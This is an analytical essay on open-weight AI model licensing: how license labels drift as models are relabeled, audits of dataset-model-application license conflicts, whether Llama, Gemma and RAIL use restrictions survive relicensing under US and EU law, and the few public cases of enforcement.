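Carelessness can produce the orderly pattern that Laufer and colleagues found. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 careless uploaders, half start from Gemma-labeled models and half from Apache-labeled ones. All of them ignore the parent's license, and nine in ten pick Apache-2.0 while the rest pick Gemma. Their choices lead to 450 changes from Gemma to Apache-2.0 and only 50 in the other direction.

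The same holds for any number of licenses. Let p be the share of these uploaders whose parent model has a given license, and q the share who pick that license for their own model. The number of changes from license i to license j is then proportional to pᵢqⱼ, so most changes between the two run from i to j whenever

qⱼ/pⱼ > qᵢ/pᵢ.

Ranking the licenses by q/p agrees with every direction of change. The close fit of Laufer's ordering is therefore what we would expect if many people chose a familiar label. Apache-2.0 is the obvious choice because it is by far the most common license on the Hub.

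*Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that licenses permitting open use were losing their share of downloads, mainly to licenses with acceptable-use policies. This finding also fits poorly with a general pull toward openness, although both could be true because the people who download models and those who relabel them can want different things. The shift in downloads suggests that restrictions were not putting many users off.

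Weak enforcement probably matters under either explanation. Stalnaker and colleagues note that software developers often give license compliance a low priority, partly because enforcement is limited, and a developer who expects no consequences has little reason to check what a template filled in. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of restrictions from datasets to models to applications. It suggests an explanation between the two, in which developers who encounter terms they cannot satisfy fall back on the permissive label they know.

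On this evidence, defaults and inattention explain the drift at least as well as a preference for openness, though nobody has measured how much each contributes. One test would be to compare children of the same parent that have automatically generated cards with those that have handwritten ones. If the license label changes much more often among models with generated cards, the software is the likelier cause. Laufer and colleagues don't report this comparison, but their public dataset includes both the cards and the labels.

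## Two audits of licenses from dataset to application

License labels can also conflict between a model and the datasets it was trained on, or between a model and the applications that use it. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It is labeled Apache-2.0 and has 21 named training datasets. In July 2026, Jewitt and colleagues reported that nine of these datasets had no declared license and three had share-alike terms, which require people who adapt a work to keep its license. They also found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use the model. A developer who checks only the model's label would not learn about the datasets' licenses.

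Stalnaker and colleagues had already studied the first half of this chain, from dataset to model, with data from July 2024. They found 43,455 pairs of a model license and a dataset license, in 623 different combinations. The two licenses matched in only 41 of the combinations, but that count understates how common matches are. Each side had only about 70 licenses, so at most about 70 combinations could match, and two of the matching ones (MIT with MIT and Apache-2.0 with Apache-2.0) make up 19% of all pairs.

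A bigger problem is that many dataset licenses are hard to identify. The most common pair, with 8,196 cases, was an Apache-2.0 model and a dataset labeled "other". A developer has to read the dataset's page to learn what "other" means. One such dataset, `dair-ai/emotion`, is listed as training data for 1,766 models, and its page limits use to "educational and research purposes only". Stalnaker and colleagues counted these pairs but did not sort them by compatibility.

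### From a line of code to a license conflict

In September 2025, Jewitt and colleagues published an audit of the whole chain from dataset to application. They collected metadata for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, and used the models' tags to link the two. To find applications, they searched GitHub for the full names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face. They found these names in Python files in 136,375 repositories.

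A model's name in a file doesn't prove that the program uses the model, because the name could be in a comment. Jewitt and colleagues therefore converted each file into a syntax tree, a representation of the code's structure that leaves out comments, and searched it for about 11,000 patterns of code that run a model. The instruction `from_pretrained("microsoft/codebert-base")` would count as use, for example. The paper gives 136,375 as the number of repositories both before and after this check, so it isn't clear how many the check removed. In their next audit, a similar check removed about 14%.

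They then identified each application's licenses with ScanCode, a program that recognizes license texts in files and can report several for one repository.

Jewitt and colleagues break each license down into permissions, duties and prohibitions. They count two licenses as conflicting if one requires something the other prohibits. For example, a model's license might require anyone who distributes a program to share its source code, while the application's license forbids sharing it.

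The audit uses a large matrix showing which licenses are compatible. Jewitt and colleagues started with an existing matrix for software licenses and added Creative Commons' official rules. They wrote their own rules for machine-learning licenses, a category in which they include RAILs and company licenses such as Llama's. They concluded that these licenses commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different license.

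| Link | Links compared | Conflicts | Most common conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 13,921 (17.5%) | Share-alike dataset, permissive model (37.4% of conflicts) |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 128,568 (35.5%) | Machine-learning license on the model, permissive license on the application (84.9%) |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 50,977 (25.0%) | Share-alike dataset, permissive application (63.4%) |

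The table covers only links where both licenses were known and fitted one of the audit's categories. It also counts links rather than models, so one popular image generator under a RAIL can add thousands of conflicts.

### Testing the 35.5%

Jewitt and colleagues checked the same links against two other matrices. The one behind the European Commission's Licensing Assistant, a tool for comparing licenses, flagged conflicts in only 3.2% of the links from model to application. The one from *PeaTMOSS* (2024), an earlier study that linked 28,575 GitHub projects to the models they use, flagged conflicts in 1.1%.

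Most of the gap comes from one type of conflict, a link from a model with a machine-learning license to an application with a permissive one. The 109,214 links of this type contribute 30.1 of the 35.5 percentage points. Without them, the rate would be 5.3%, close to the EU figure.

The lower figures aren't better estimates, though. Jewitt and colleagues point out that the EU matrix has no rules for use restrictions in model licenses. It would presumably miss a clear breach, such as a program that ships a copy of Stable Diffusion's weights with only an MIT license.

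The 17.5% for datasets and models depends less on the new rules, because most of the conflicts involve older share-alike, non-commercial and copyleft licenses. The EU matrix still gives 12.1% for those links, but the *PeaTMOSS* matrix gives only 1.4%, so the choice of matrix matters for older licenses too.

The rule behind most of the 35.5% also goes beyond the audit's own definition of a conflict. A RAIL may require that its use restrictions be included, but MIT doesn't prohibit including them. A repository can contain an MIT license for the code and a RAIL for the model without contradiction. A conflict exists only if the application had to include the model's terms and didn't.

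A stricter definition leads to a much higher rate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, count a conflict whenever a downstream license is more permissive than the upstream one on any of 23 terms. They found at least one conflict in 52% of their 68,778 chains of applications, models and datasets. But they count even an MIT-licensed program that uses an Apache-2.0 model, because the two licenses differ on patents and attribution. These rates therefore depend as much on the definition of a conflict as on what developers do.

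### Has an MIT-licensed application relicensed its model?

Jewitt and colleagues write in their abstract that 35.5% of links from model to application "eliminate restrictive license clauses by relicensing under permissive terms". That description seems wrong for many applications.

Suppose a developer publishes an image editor under the MIT license, and one line of its code downloads Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face. The repository contains no weights. The MIT license covers the developer's code, and anyone who runs the program gets the model from Hugging Face under the license on its page. The CreativeML license's flow-down clause doesn't apply, because the developer has distributed neither the model nor a derivative.

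The answer changes if the developer puts the weights in the repository or an installer. It also changes if they run the model on their own server for other people, because the CreativeML clause covers remote access too. Meta's Llama 3.2 license also covers products and services that contain the model. The audit establishes only that an application's code uses a model, so it can't distinguish these cases from that of the image editor.

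Another of the audit's findings supports this objection. Among repositories that use proprietary models through a company's online service, 81.5% also had permissive licenses. Those developers never had the weights to relicense. They put permissive licenses on their own code, and developers who use open-weight models may be doing the same. Jewitt and colleagues present this figure as preliminary and leave open how such licenses fit with the services' terms.

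They count the image editor because they believe the duty to include the model's terms applies whatever license the code has. They also argue that developers treat models as ordinary software libraries and overlook the terms. This concern is well founded in practice, because a clinic that installs an MIT-licensed application may never open the model's page and so never learn of the CreativeML ban on medical advice, even if the application's developer did nothing wrong.

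Developers rarely include the model's terms even as an extra file. Jewitt and colleagues' July 2026 study counted a license category as preserved if it appeared anywhere among an application's licenses, so an application with both MIT and a RAIL would count as preserving the RAIL category. Machine-learning licenses were preserved in only 4.2% of links from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, and had known licenses, 314 had dropped its license category.

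Wang and colleagues reported 60 conflicts to the projects concerned. Developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and had not yet answered the other 40. Six of the confirmed cases were MIT-licensed applications that used models with RAILs or the Llama 2 license, and developers had fixed four of these. So some developers accept Jewitt's view once someone raises it. But this is weak evidence about the law, because changing a license file may be easier than arguing about it. Wang and colleagues also chose active, popular projects whose problems could be solved by changing the license declaration.

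Most developers have probably never considered whether their project's license is compatible with a model's. Wang and colleagues read 337 license discussions on GitHub, and only six were about this.

The 35.5% figure is best read as a rough measure of how often an application's licenses omit the model's terms. The share of developers who broke a model's license is probably much lower. To estimate that share, researchers would have to check which applications distribute or host the model and which only download it.

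### Conflicts that a new label can fix

Jewitt and colleagues also built LicenseRec, a prototype that uses their matrix to detect license conflicts and suggest a different license. It finds the licenses compatible with those of every model and dataset an application depends on, then ranks them by how often developers use them. If no license is compatible with all of them, changing the application's license can't resolve the conflict.

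Suppose a developer trains a model on a CC BY-SA dataset and labels the model MIT. If the dataset's terms extend to the model, as the audit assumes, the developer can fix the conflict by changing the label to CC BY-SA. But suppose the developer also used a CC BY-NC-SA dataset. CC BY-SA requires the license on adaptations to allow commercial use, and CC BY-NC-SA requires it to forbid commercial use. No label satisfies both, so the developer would have to retrain the model without one of the datasets.

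LicenseRec found at least one suitable license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, and for 78.0% of those between datasets and models. Jewitt and colleagues describe 14.2% of the conflicts between datasets and models as unresolvable and don't explain the remaining 7.8%.

Their example of an unresolvable conflict is a model trained on non-commercial data. On its own, this conflict seems resolvable, because the developer could give the model a non-commercial license too. But that wouldn't make the model usable in a commercial product, so a company building one would need a different model or permission from the dataset's owner.

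The 86.4% is the share of conflicts for which the matrix contains an answer, not a measure of accuracy. Jewitt and colleagues compared their matrix with other matrices rather than with lawyers' judgments. Most of these conflicts involve a permissive application and a model with a machine-learning license. For these, LicenseRec would presumably recommend replacing the application's license, though adding a copy of the model's terms next to it might be enough.

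### Permissive labels without license texts

A dataset or model can carry the permissive label its owner intended and still lack the license text and copyright notices that redistributors have to pass on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked how often datasets and models include these documents. They use "permissive washing" to mean labeling something as free to use while omitting them. They selected items by their labels and did not study anyone's intentions, so their results are not evidence of the deceit the term suggests.

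For this audit, published in February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues assembled 124,278 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. The chains contain 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. In 28,724 chains, all three items were labeled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. They searched the items in those chains for a license text that matched the standard wording by at least 90% and for a notice naming a copyright holder.

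| | Number checked | License text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the permissively labeled models lacked the license text. Large organizations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organizations on Hugging Face, only seven had both documents. None of the 116 from Google or the 133 from Meta included the license text.

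The search method doesn't explain these results. Jewitt and colleagues searched only files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE and README. To check this method, they scanned every file of 364 models and found that the search by name had missed all the license information in only eight.

However, the contrast with applications is partly due to how the permissive group was selected. Models were included because of a label in their metadata, and applications because ScanCode had found a permissive license in their files, so applications without license files were less likely to be included. The full set of chains allows a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still wide, with no LICENSE file in 93.4% of models and 39.8% of applications.

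Jewitt and colleagues attribute the gap to the design of the two websites. GitHub developers conventionally put a LICENSE file in a project's main folder. On Hugging Face, the `license` field in the model card's header can make a separate license text seem unnecessary.

They also tested whether applications keep a model's copyright notice. Starting from the few models with both documents, they found 2,104 links to applications and searched each application's files for the notice, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Only 121 applications (5.75% of the links) contained it. The objection about the image editor applies here too, because MIT requires the notice in copies of the work, and a program that only downloads a model doesn't contain a copy. Developers who list a software library as a requirement don't usually copy its notice into their own repository either. A missing notice therefore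 doesn't show that an application broke a license.

### Whether a label alone gives permission

Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they aren't lawyers, argue that a license label without the license text leaves users in an uncertain legal position. The text contains the permission and its conditions, so without it, it's unclear what the owner has allowed. Reuse may then fall outside the license, as if the model had none.

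They cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case in which a US appeals court treated the conditions of an open-source license as enforceable under copyright law, and a 2024 decision in which a Paris appeals court awarded substantial damages against the telecom company Orange for violating the GPL. But in both cases the defendant had ignored the conditions of someone else's license, and neither involved an owner who had announced a license and left out its text.

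An owner who labels their own model "apache-2.0" has publicly told people that they may use it under a well-known license whose fixed text anyone can look up. US law doesn't require a non-exclusive license to be in writing, and courts can infer one from an owner's conduct, so an owner who sued a user for relying on the label would have a weak case. The owner also breaks no condition by leaving out the license text, because the duty to pass it on falls on people who redistribute the model.

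Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* provide another source of permission. According to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, anyone who makes a repository public grants every user a license to use, reproduce, distribute and adapt its content "through our Services and functionalities". It is therefore doubtful that all rights are reserved in a public model without a license text. But the quoted words may limit the permission to what users do on Hugging Face, so a company that runs the model on its own computers may not be able to rely on it.

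The counterview seems stronger for a model labeled by its owner, at least when someone only wants to use the model. Missing documents matter more when people redistribute it, and more for MIT than for Apache-2.0. Someone who redistributes an Apache-2.0 model can add the standard license text. The MIT text includes a line naming the copyright holder, and if the owner never supplied a name, a redistributor has to guess it or leave it out.

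The audit's checks also can't detect a label that the uploader had no right to choose. In the invented chain from A to D, B would pass both checks if its developer added the full Apache-2.0 text and a copyright notice.

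## Whether Llama and Gemma use restrictions survive relicensing

In the invented chain, A's restrictions may still apply to models B, C and D, even though they are labeled Apache. The answer depends partly on the wording of A's license and partly on the unsettled question of how courts would treat model weights.

### What the licenses demand of distributors

Meta's Llama 4 license covers anyone who distributes the model, a derivative, or a product that contains either. Distributors must supply a copy of the agreement, display "Built with Llama", follow the naming rule, and keep a text file with Meta's copyright notice. Their own use must comply with Meta's acceptable-use policy, but no clause expressly requires them to make recipients promise to comply too. Meta relies instead on the opening of the agreement, under which anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model accepts the agreement's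 terms.

Google's terms for Gemma models before Gemma 4 go further, as does the CreativeML license for Stable Diffusion. Both have flow-down clauses.

| | Llama 4 | Gemma terms | CreativeML Open RAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the terms for recipients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notices | Meta's copyright notice | A notice pointing to the terms; a mark on changed files | Existing notices; a mark on changed files |
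| Name and branding | "Built with Llama"; name begins with "Llama" | No rule | No rule |
| Duty to bind recipients to the use restrictions | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| After a breach | Meta may terminate; the user must delete the Llama materials | Google may terminate; the user must delete Gemma and its derivatives | No general termination clause |

The licenses forbid many of the same uses. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses, including Llama 2's and a RAIL for the language model BLOOM, into 22 types. Almost all the licenses had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

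Llama's license also limits what a developer can pass on. Meta's grant is "non-transferable" and doesn't mention a right to sublicense, which would let the developer give other people permission. A developer who fine-tunes Llama owns their changes and can therefore offer them under Apache-2.0, but Meta still owns the original, and nothing in the license lets the developer offer that part on the same terms. Another clause implies that Meta's terms apply to recipients directly, because it exempts people who receive Llama inside a finished product from the rule about companies with more than 700 million users, but not from the use policy.

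### Which models carry these terms

License terms differ between versions of the same model family. The Llama 3 license forbade using the model or its output to improve any other large language model, in a clause quoted in *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025). Meta dropped the clause three months later in Llama 3.1, according to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two texts. Under the Llama 3.2 license, developers may train other models on Llama's output, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama".

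In Llama 4's acceptable-use policy, Meta withholds the rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people living in the European Union and companies based there. The exclusion doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the models. A German company that downloads an Apache-labeled fine-tune of such a model would thus have no license from Meta, even if it followed all of Meta's use restrictions.

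According to Meta's FAQ, fine-tuning Llama for additional languages is still subject to the community license and use policy, even though Meta's newer Muse Glimmer is under Apache-2.0.

Restrictive terms remain common among popular models. Of the 500 that Chae and colleagues examined, 17.8% had a custom license with use restrictions, such as Llama's or a RAIL, and another 3.4% were Gemma models.

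### The argument for survival

The case that A's restrictions survive a new label has four steps.

1. A's developer owns a right, normally copyright, in A's weights.
2. B, C and D still contain protected parts of A.
3. B's developer could not give others more permission than A's developer had granted.
4. A's restrictions therefore bind everyone who uses B, C or D.

The third step is sound, and it is RedMonk's reason for calling Apache labels on Llama derivatives ineffective. But the conclusion is too strong even if the other steps hold. They would show that a user of D needs permission from A's developer, but not that the user has promised anything. If A's developer has a copyright, it could tell the user to follow A's terms or stop copying the model. To sue for breach of contract, it would also need an agreement with that user.

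### Copyright in the weights

The first step is the most doubtful. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in most cases.

Their main reason is that copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements, and it has refused to register images that a model generated from a prompt. A model's developer chooses the training data and methods, but the training process sets the individual weights. Henderson and Lemley consider the developer's influence at least as indirect as a prompt writer's. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

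Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a long string of numbers that no person wrote directly. They argue that compiled software contains a programmer's expression because a compiler translates code the programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

A developer could also claim copyright in a model's weights by arguing that its choice of training data was creative, as the choice of poems for an anthology can be. But most developers collect and filter web text automatically, and even a protected dataset wouldn't make the model trained on it a protected copy. The code that runs a model probably does have copyright, but users can run the weights with other software. A developer could also argue that the model has memorized texts the developer owns, but AI companies would be reluctant to do so because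 authors who are suing them argue that models contain copies of the authors' books.

No court has confirmed this analysis. Chae and colleagues share the doubt and note that there is no settled precedent. Meta's lawyers seem to have worded the Llama licenses to avoid the problem. The licenses grant permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" in the model, which works whether or not those rights include copyright.

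Direct replies to Henderson and Lemley are scarce. Duan and colleagues argue that reusing models can violate licenses and that violations then spread to later derivatives, but they list uncertainty about copyright among the objections to their position. This uncertainty is a good reason for a company to be careful, since a developer who ignores Llama's terms is betting on how a court will rule, but it isn't evidence that the weights are copyrighted.

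The same doubt applies to B's Apache license. If nobody owns A's weights, B's developer may not own the altered weights either, in which case the license grants permission that nobody needed.

### How much of A is left in D

Suppose that copyright does protect A's weights, and that one of those weights is 0.80. Fine-tuning changes it to 0.82 in B. C's developer averages that with the matching weight of the unrelated model, 0.10, and gets 0.46. D's developer rounds this to 0.5. Every weight in D comes from a weight in A through the same steps, but few may still resemble the originals.

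It is therefore an open question whether D still contains protected parts of A. US courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to the original, a test they developed for works such as novels, songs and programs. A quantized copy made directly from A would presumably meet that test, since it is the whole model at lower precision. An ordinary fine-tune is also an easy case if its weights stay close to the parent's. The answer is much less clear after a merge with an unrelated model, and it could depend on whether the court compared the models' weights or their behavior.

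Adapters and student models trained on model A's answers contain none of A's weights. The Gemma terms and the CreativeML license count such student models as derivatives, but that definition can't extend copyright to them, so it can only work as a contract term.

In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant defends clauses that extend a model's license to its students, the models trained on its output. The participant argues that someone who downloads a model and accepts its license could promise to release any student under the same terms, even if the output has no copyright. The participant concedes that this promise wouldn't bind a person who trained on publicly posted answers and never saw the license. Proving that one model is a student of another would also be expensive.

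### Conditions and promises

If copyright protects A's weights, the remedy for breaking a license term depends on whether the term is a condition or a promise. Someone who breaks a condition has no permission to copy the weights, so copying them infringes copyright. If the term is only a promise, the permission remains and the person owes compensation for the breach.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the 2008 appeal over open-source software for model railroads, depended on whether a license requirement was a promise or a condition. A company had copied files without the credits that the license required. The trial court treated the credits as promises and refused to order the company to stop on copyright grounds. The appeals court reversed this part of the ruling because the license allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms, and that wording sets a condition.

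By that test, the flow-down clauses in the CreativeML license and the Gemma terms look like conditions. CreativeML allows distribution "provided that" the distributor meets a list of requirements, and Gemma allows it only "if" the distributor does. Llama's license is less clear. Meta grants the license in one sentence and then lists what distributors "shall" do, which sounds more like a set of promises. Meta was explicit about companies with more than 700 million users, which are "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" without a separate license.

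The ban on harmful uses is harder to enforce as a condition of the license. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the US appeals court for California and neighboring states considered a rule against using bots to play *World of Warcraft*. It held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term relates to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement. A requirement to pass on A's restrictions when distributing B meets that test, but a ban on using B to harass someone probably doesn't.

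### People who never agreed

Without copyright, A's developer has to rely on contract. As Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't."

US courts generally enforce online terms if the user had to click to accept them. They are less consistent when a notice near a button only mentions the terms, and they usually don't enforce terms the user would have had to look for. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official repository has to accept the license first. Meta drafted its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) to bind other people too, with the words "If you access or use Llama 4, you agree." That wording probably has no effect on someone who downloads a relabeled fine-tune from another account and sees neither the license nor the policy.

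Flow-down clauses are meant to solve this problem by creating a new agreement at every step, but each agreement depends on the previous distributor keeping their promise to pass on the restrictions. B's developer did not, so C's developer received no restrictions to accept or pass on. One such omission breaks the chain of agreements for everyone further down. Courts have sometimes held later owners of a piece of software to its original terms, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work where nobody owns the thing the terms are attached to.

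Even a valid contract may be unenforceable because federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, since a company could otherwise use a contract to create the missing right. US courts disagree about when contract claims are preempted. Some follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision, and generally enforce the contract, while others find preemption more readily. In 2022, an appeals court in New York rejected the lyrics site Genius's attempt to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius didn't own. In 2024, a judge in California similarly rejected X's attempt to stop a company from copying its users' public posts.

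Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to be more enforceable than bans on competition. A rule against impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than controlling copying. Naming rules and limits on modifying a model are more open to legal challenge because they directly concern copying and adaptation.

The flow-down clause seems vulnerable for the same reason, because it limits distribution. If so, copyright law would support the flow-down clause better than a ban on harassment, and contract law would do the reverse. This is a problem for A's developer, because the ban works best as a contract and people further down the chain haven't signed one.

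### Outside the United States

Henderson and Lemley also cite arguments that cast doubt on copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law. The EU has a separate database right, which the US lacks, but it may not cover weights. It protects investment in collecting existing data. The EU's top court has held that investment in creating new data doesn't count, and training arguably creates the weights.

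The UK's 1988 copyright act offers a better argument. It treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, which might cover a company that trained a model. The weights would still have to be a type of work that the act protects.

Use restrictions may be easier to enforce as contracts in Europe. American preemption has no direct EU equivalent, and in *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) the EU's top court allowed the owner of an unprotected database to restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. By analogy, a European court might enforce a use restriction against someone who had accepted it, even if the weights had no copyright. Enforcement would still require an agreement, so this wouldn't help against a user of D. For Llama, the difference may not matter much, because the license is governed by California law and gives California's courts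 exclusive jurisdiction, even for European users.

### What A's developer can demand

B's developer is the easiest to pursue, assuming they clicked to accept A's license. A's developer can demand that B's developer restore the license and pass on the restrictions. If A's license has a termination clause like Google's, A's developer can also end the agreement and demand that B be deleted, though this would not remove the copies other people already have. Damages would be hard to win, because A's developer gave the model away for free and would struggle to prove a loss. If A is protected by copyright, A's developer could also seek a court order against further distribution without relying on the contract. An American company would first have to apply to register A with the Copyright Office, so the question of human authorship would come up at the start.

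If B's developer trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, computer-crime law wouldn't add much. Henderson and Lemley argue that removing safeguards from weights a company has handed over is not hacking, because the user already had access to the whole model.

C's developer made no agreement with A's developer. If A's weights have no copyright, C's developer can probably ignore a demand letter from A's developer. C's developer might still be liable if they knew about A's terms and persuaded B's developer to break them, but copyright law may preempt that claim too. If A's weights have copyright and C still contains protected parts of them, C's developer has been distributing an unauthorized derivative. Good faith is no defense to infringement in the US, although it can reduce damages. In practice, A's developer would probably ask C's developer to add the missing terms or take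 the model down.

The user of D who saw only "Apache-2.0" never agreed to A's terms, so A's developer can make demands of them only if copyright protects A. If it does, the developer could tell the user to accept A's terms or stop using D, though this claim is uncertain because it is unclear how much of A survived the merge. The user would have little recourse against D's maker, because Apache-2.0 expressly excludes any warranty that the distributor had the right to license the work.

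Using D for harassment, fraud or the unlicensed practice of medicine can be illegal whatever the license. But the user may not be bound by restrictions that go beyond the law, such as the CreativeML license's general ban on giving medical advice.

A's restrictions probably bind B's developer. In the United States, they probably don't bind C's developer or D's user, but I am less confident of this because a single court decision recognizing copyright in weights could reverse it.

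### DeepSeek's Llama and Qwen models

DeepSeek's distilled models raise the same issue, even though the company disclosed their parent models. It released six in January 2025, four based on Qwen models licensed under Apache-2.0 and two based on Llama 3.1 and 3.3. DeepSeek labeled all six as MIT-licensed.

Relicensing is mostly unproblematic for the Qwen models, since Apache-2.0 allows it if the notices stay and imposes no use restrictions that could be lost.

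For the distilled models built on Llama, the MIT label can cover only what DeepSeek added, which is the difference between the distilled model's weights and Llama's. Meta's license lets DeepSeek own its modifications, so DeepSeek can offer that difference under MIT. But the file that people download contains the sum of Llama's weights and DeepSeek's changes, and nobody can run the changes without Llama's weights.

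DeepSeek acknowledges this by naming the Llama licenses in the models' documentation. Unlike the user of D, a user who reads the whole page has notice of Meta's restrictions. But notice isn't the same as agreement, and the user didn't click on anything from Meta. The license field contains only `mit`. If a hobbyist made a quantized copy and kept only the MIT label, the next user would be in the same position as the user of D.

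DeepSeek is in the position of B's developer. Meta's license requires the model's name to begin with "Llama", but one of the models is called `DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B`. On a literal reading, that is a breach unless Meta has agreed to the name. The naming requirement is also the sort of term that Henderson and Lemley think preemption is most likely to defeat.

DeepSeek had no power to waive Meta's use restrictions, so the MIT License's permission to use a work without limitation can't remove them. A cautious company that wants to use the Llama versions would treat Meta's policy as binding. For many purposes, it could avoid the question by using one of the Qwen versions.

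### A use policy beside an Apache license

The problem is different when the owner of a base model releases it under Apache-2.0 and also publishes a list of forbidden uses, as Alibaba has done with many Qwen models. Here the owner has actually granted the broad permission.

Section 2 of Apache-2.0 gives everyone an irrevocable license to copy, adapt and distribute the work. Section 4 lists what redistributors must do, such as including the license and marking changed files. Neither section limits what people may use the work for. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no room for a use policy, and that the license will often override one. They also cite section 9 to show that users need not accept the license. That seems to be a mistake, though their main argument doesn't depend on it. Section 9 of Apache-2.0 is about offering warranties, and the GPL's section 9 is the one that covers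 acceptance.

A use policy could still bind people as a separate contract. Alibaba could, for example, make users click to accept the policy before downloading a model. But Apache-2.0 would let the first user pass the model on, under the same license, to someone who had accepted nothing. A court might also decide that a company that publishes two conflicting documents is bound by the more generous one. Qwen's policy is even weaker, because users get no notice of it from a model's page or license.

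A company can restrict use more easily when it controls access to the model. NVIDIA offers Muse Glimmer through its own online service under its own model agreement, while noting that the base model is under Apache-2.0. Users of the service need NVIDIA's permission to access its computers, so NVIDIA can set terms for them. Anyone who dislikes those terms can instead download the model from Meta under Apache-2.0. In the model card, Meta "strongly" recommends additional safeguards, but a user who ignores this recommendation hasn't broken the license.

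Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache license with the use policy attached as an exhibit, so that anyone who received the license would also receive the restrictions. This would remove the contradiction between the two documents, but the license would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which doesn't allow restrictions on fields of use. Enforcing the restrictions would still depend on either copyright in the weights or the agreement of each new user.

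## How often use restrictions have been enforced

The legal doubts about copyright and contract matter most in court, and a developer who finds someone breaking a model's use restrictions has cheaper options to try before resorting to a lawsuit. It can send the person a private notice asking them to stop, or ask a hub to remove the model. If it runs the model on its own servers or approves each download, it can cut off the person's access. It can also terminate the license, which ends the person's permission but leaves the files on their computer.

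### The public record

Private notices and termination letters rarely become public, so the record consists mostly of removals and companies' statements. The table lists the known cases up to December 2026, including some in which nobody invoked a license.

| Model | Term invoked | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, a fine-tune of GPT-J (2022) | None | Hugging Face | Blocked access |
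| Voice models of Xi Jinping (2022 and 2023) | Ban on political activities in the underlying software's license | Hugging Face, after requests it attributes to the software's author | Removed the models |
| ChatBIT, built on Llama (2024) | Llama's ban on military use | Meta | Called the use unauthorized; no further step known |
| Models imitating real people (May 2025) | Civitai's new site rule | Civitai, under pressure from payment companies | Deleted at least 50,000 models |
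| Reposted copies of those models (July 2025) | Hugging Face's content policy | Hugging Face, after a journalist's inquiry | Removed some |
| 563 derivatives of Stability AI's models (July 2025) | Stability AI's ban on sexually explicit content | Civitai | Blocked them in its image generator but not for download |
| FLUX image models (as of 2026) | The developer's licenses and policies | Black Forest Labs | Sent takedown requests; number unpublished |

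The Xi Jinping and Stability AI cases are the only two known where a website restricted derivatives because of an upstream license or use policy.

The table contains no lawsuits. A news search found only lawsuits about training data, and none over a use restriction in an open-weight model's license. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) also describes such clauses as untested in court. The dispute over the coding tool Cursor and the Chinese model Kimi was about disclosure and credit, not a forbidden use.

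Hugging Face publishes the takedown requests it receives in *Takedown notices*, which listed 15 between June 2022 and July 2024 and which staff were still updating in May 2026. Three of the 15 came from so-vits-svc, the software project behind the Xi Jinping models. Others came from organizations such as The New York Times and the Pokémon Company, probably over copyright or trademarks. Even a notice from an AI developer may not be about how people use a model. Stability AI sent one about Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, and the users who discussed it in *Legal issue(s)* argued over whose model it was.

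The list omits at least one removal, that of GPT-4chan, presumably because nobody had sent a formal request. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how a YouTuber made the model by fine-tuning the language model GPT-J on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, then used it to post there more than 30,000 times. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep the model up with more warnings and no online demo. Staff then blocked it completely, although the company had no content policy for such cases.

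In its update for the first half of 2025, GitHub combined government requests based on local law with those based on GitHub's own terms, which makes it harder to tell which grounds a government relied on.

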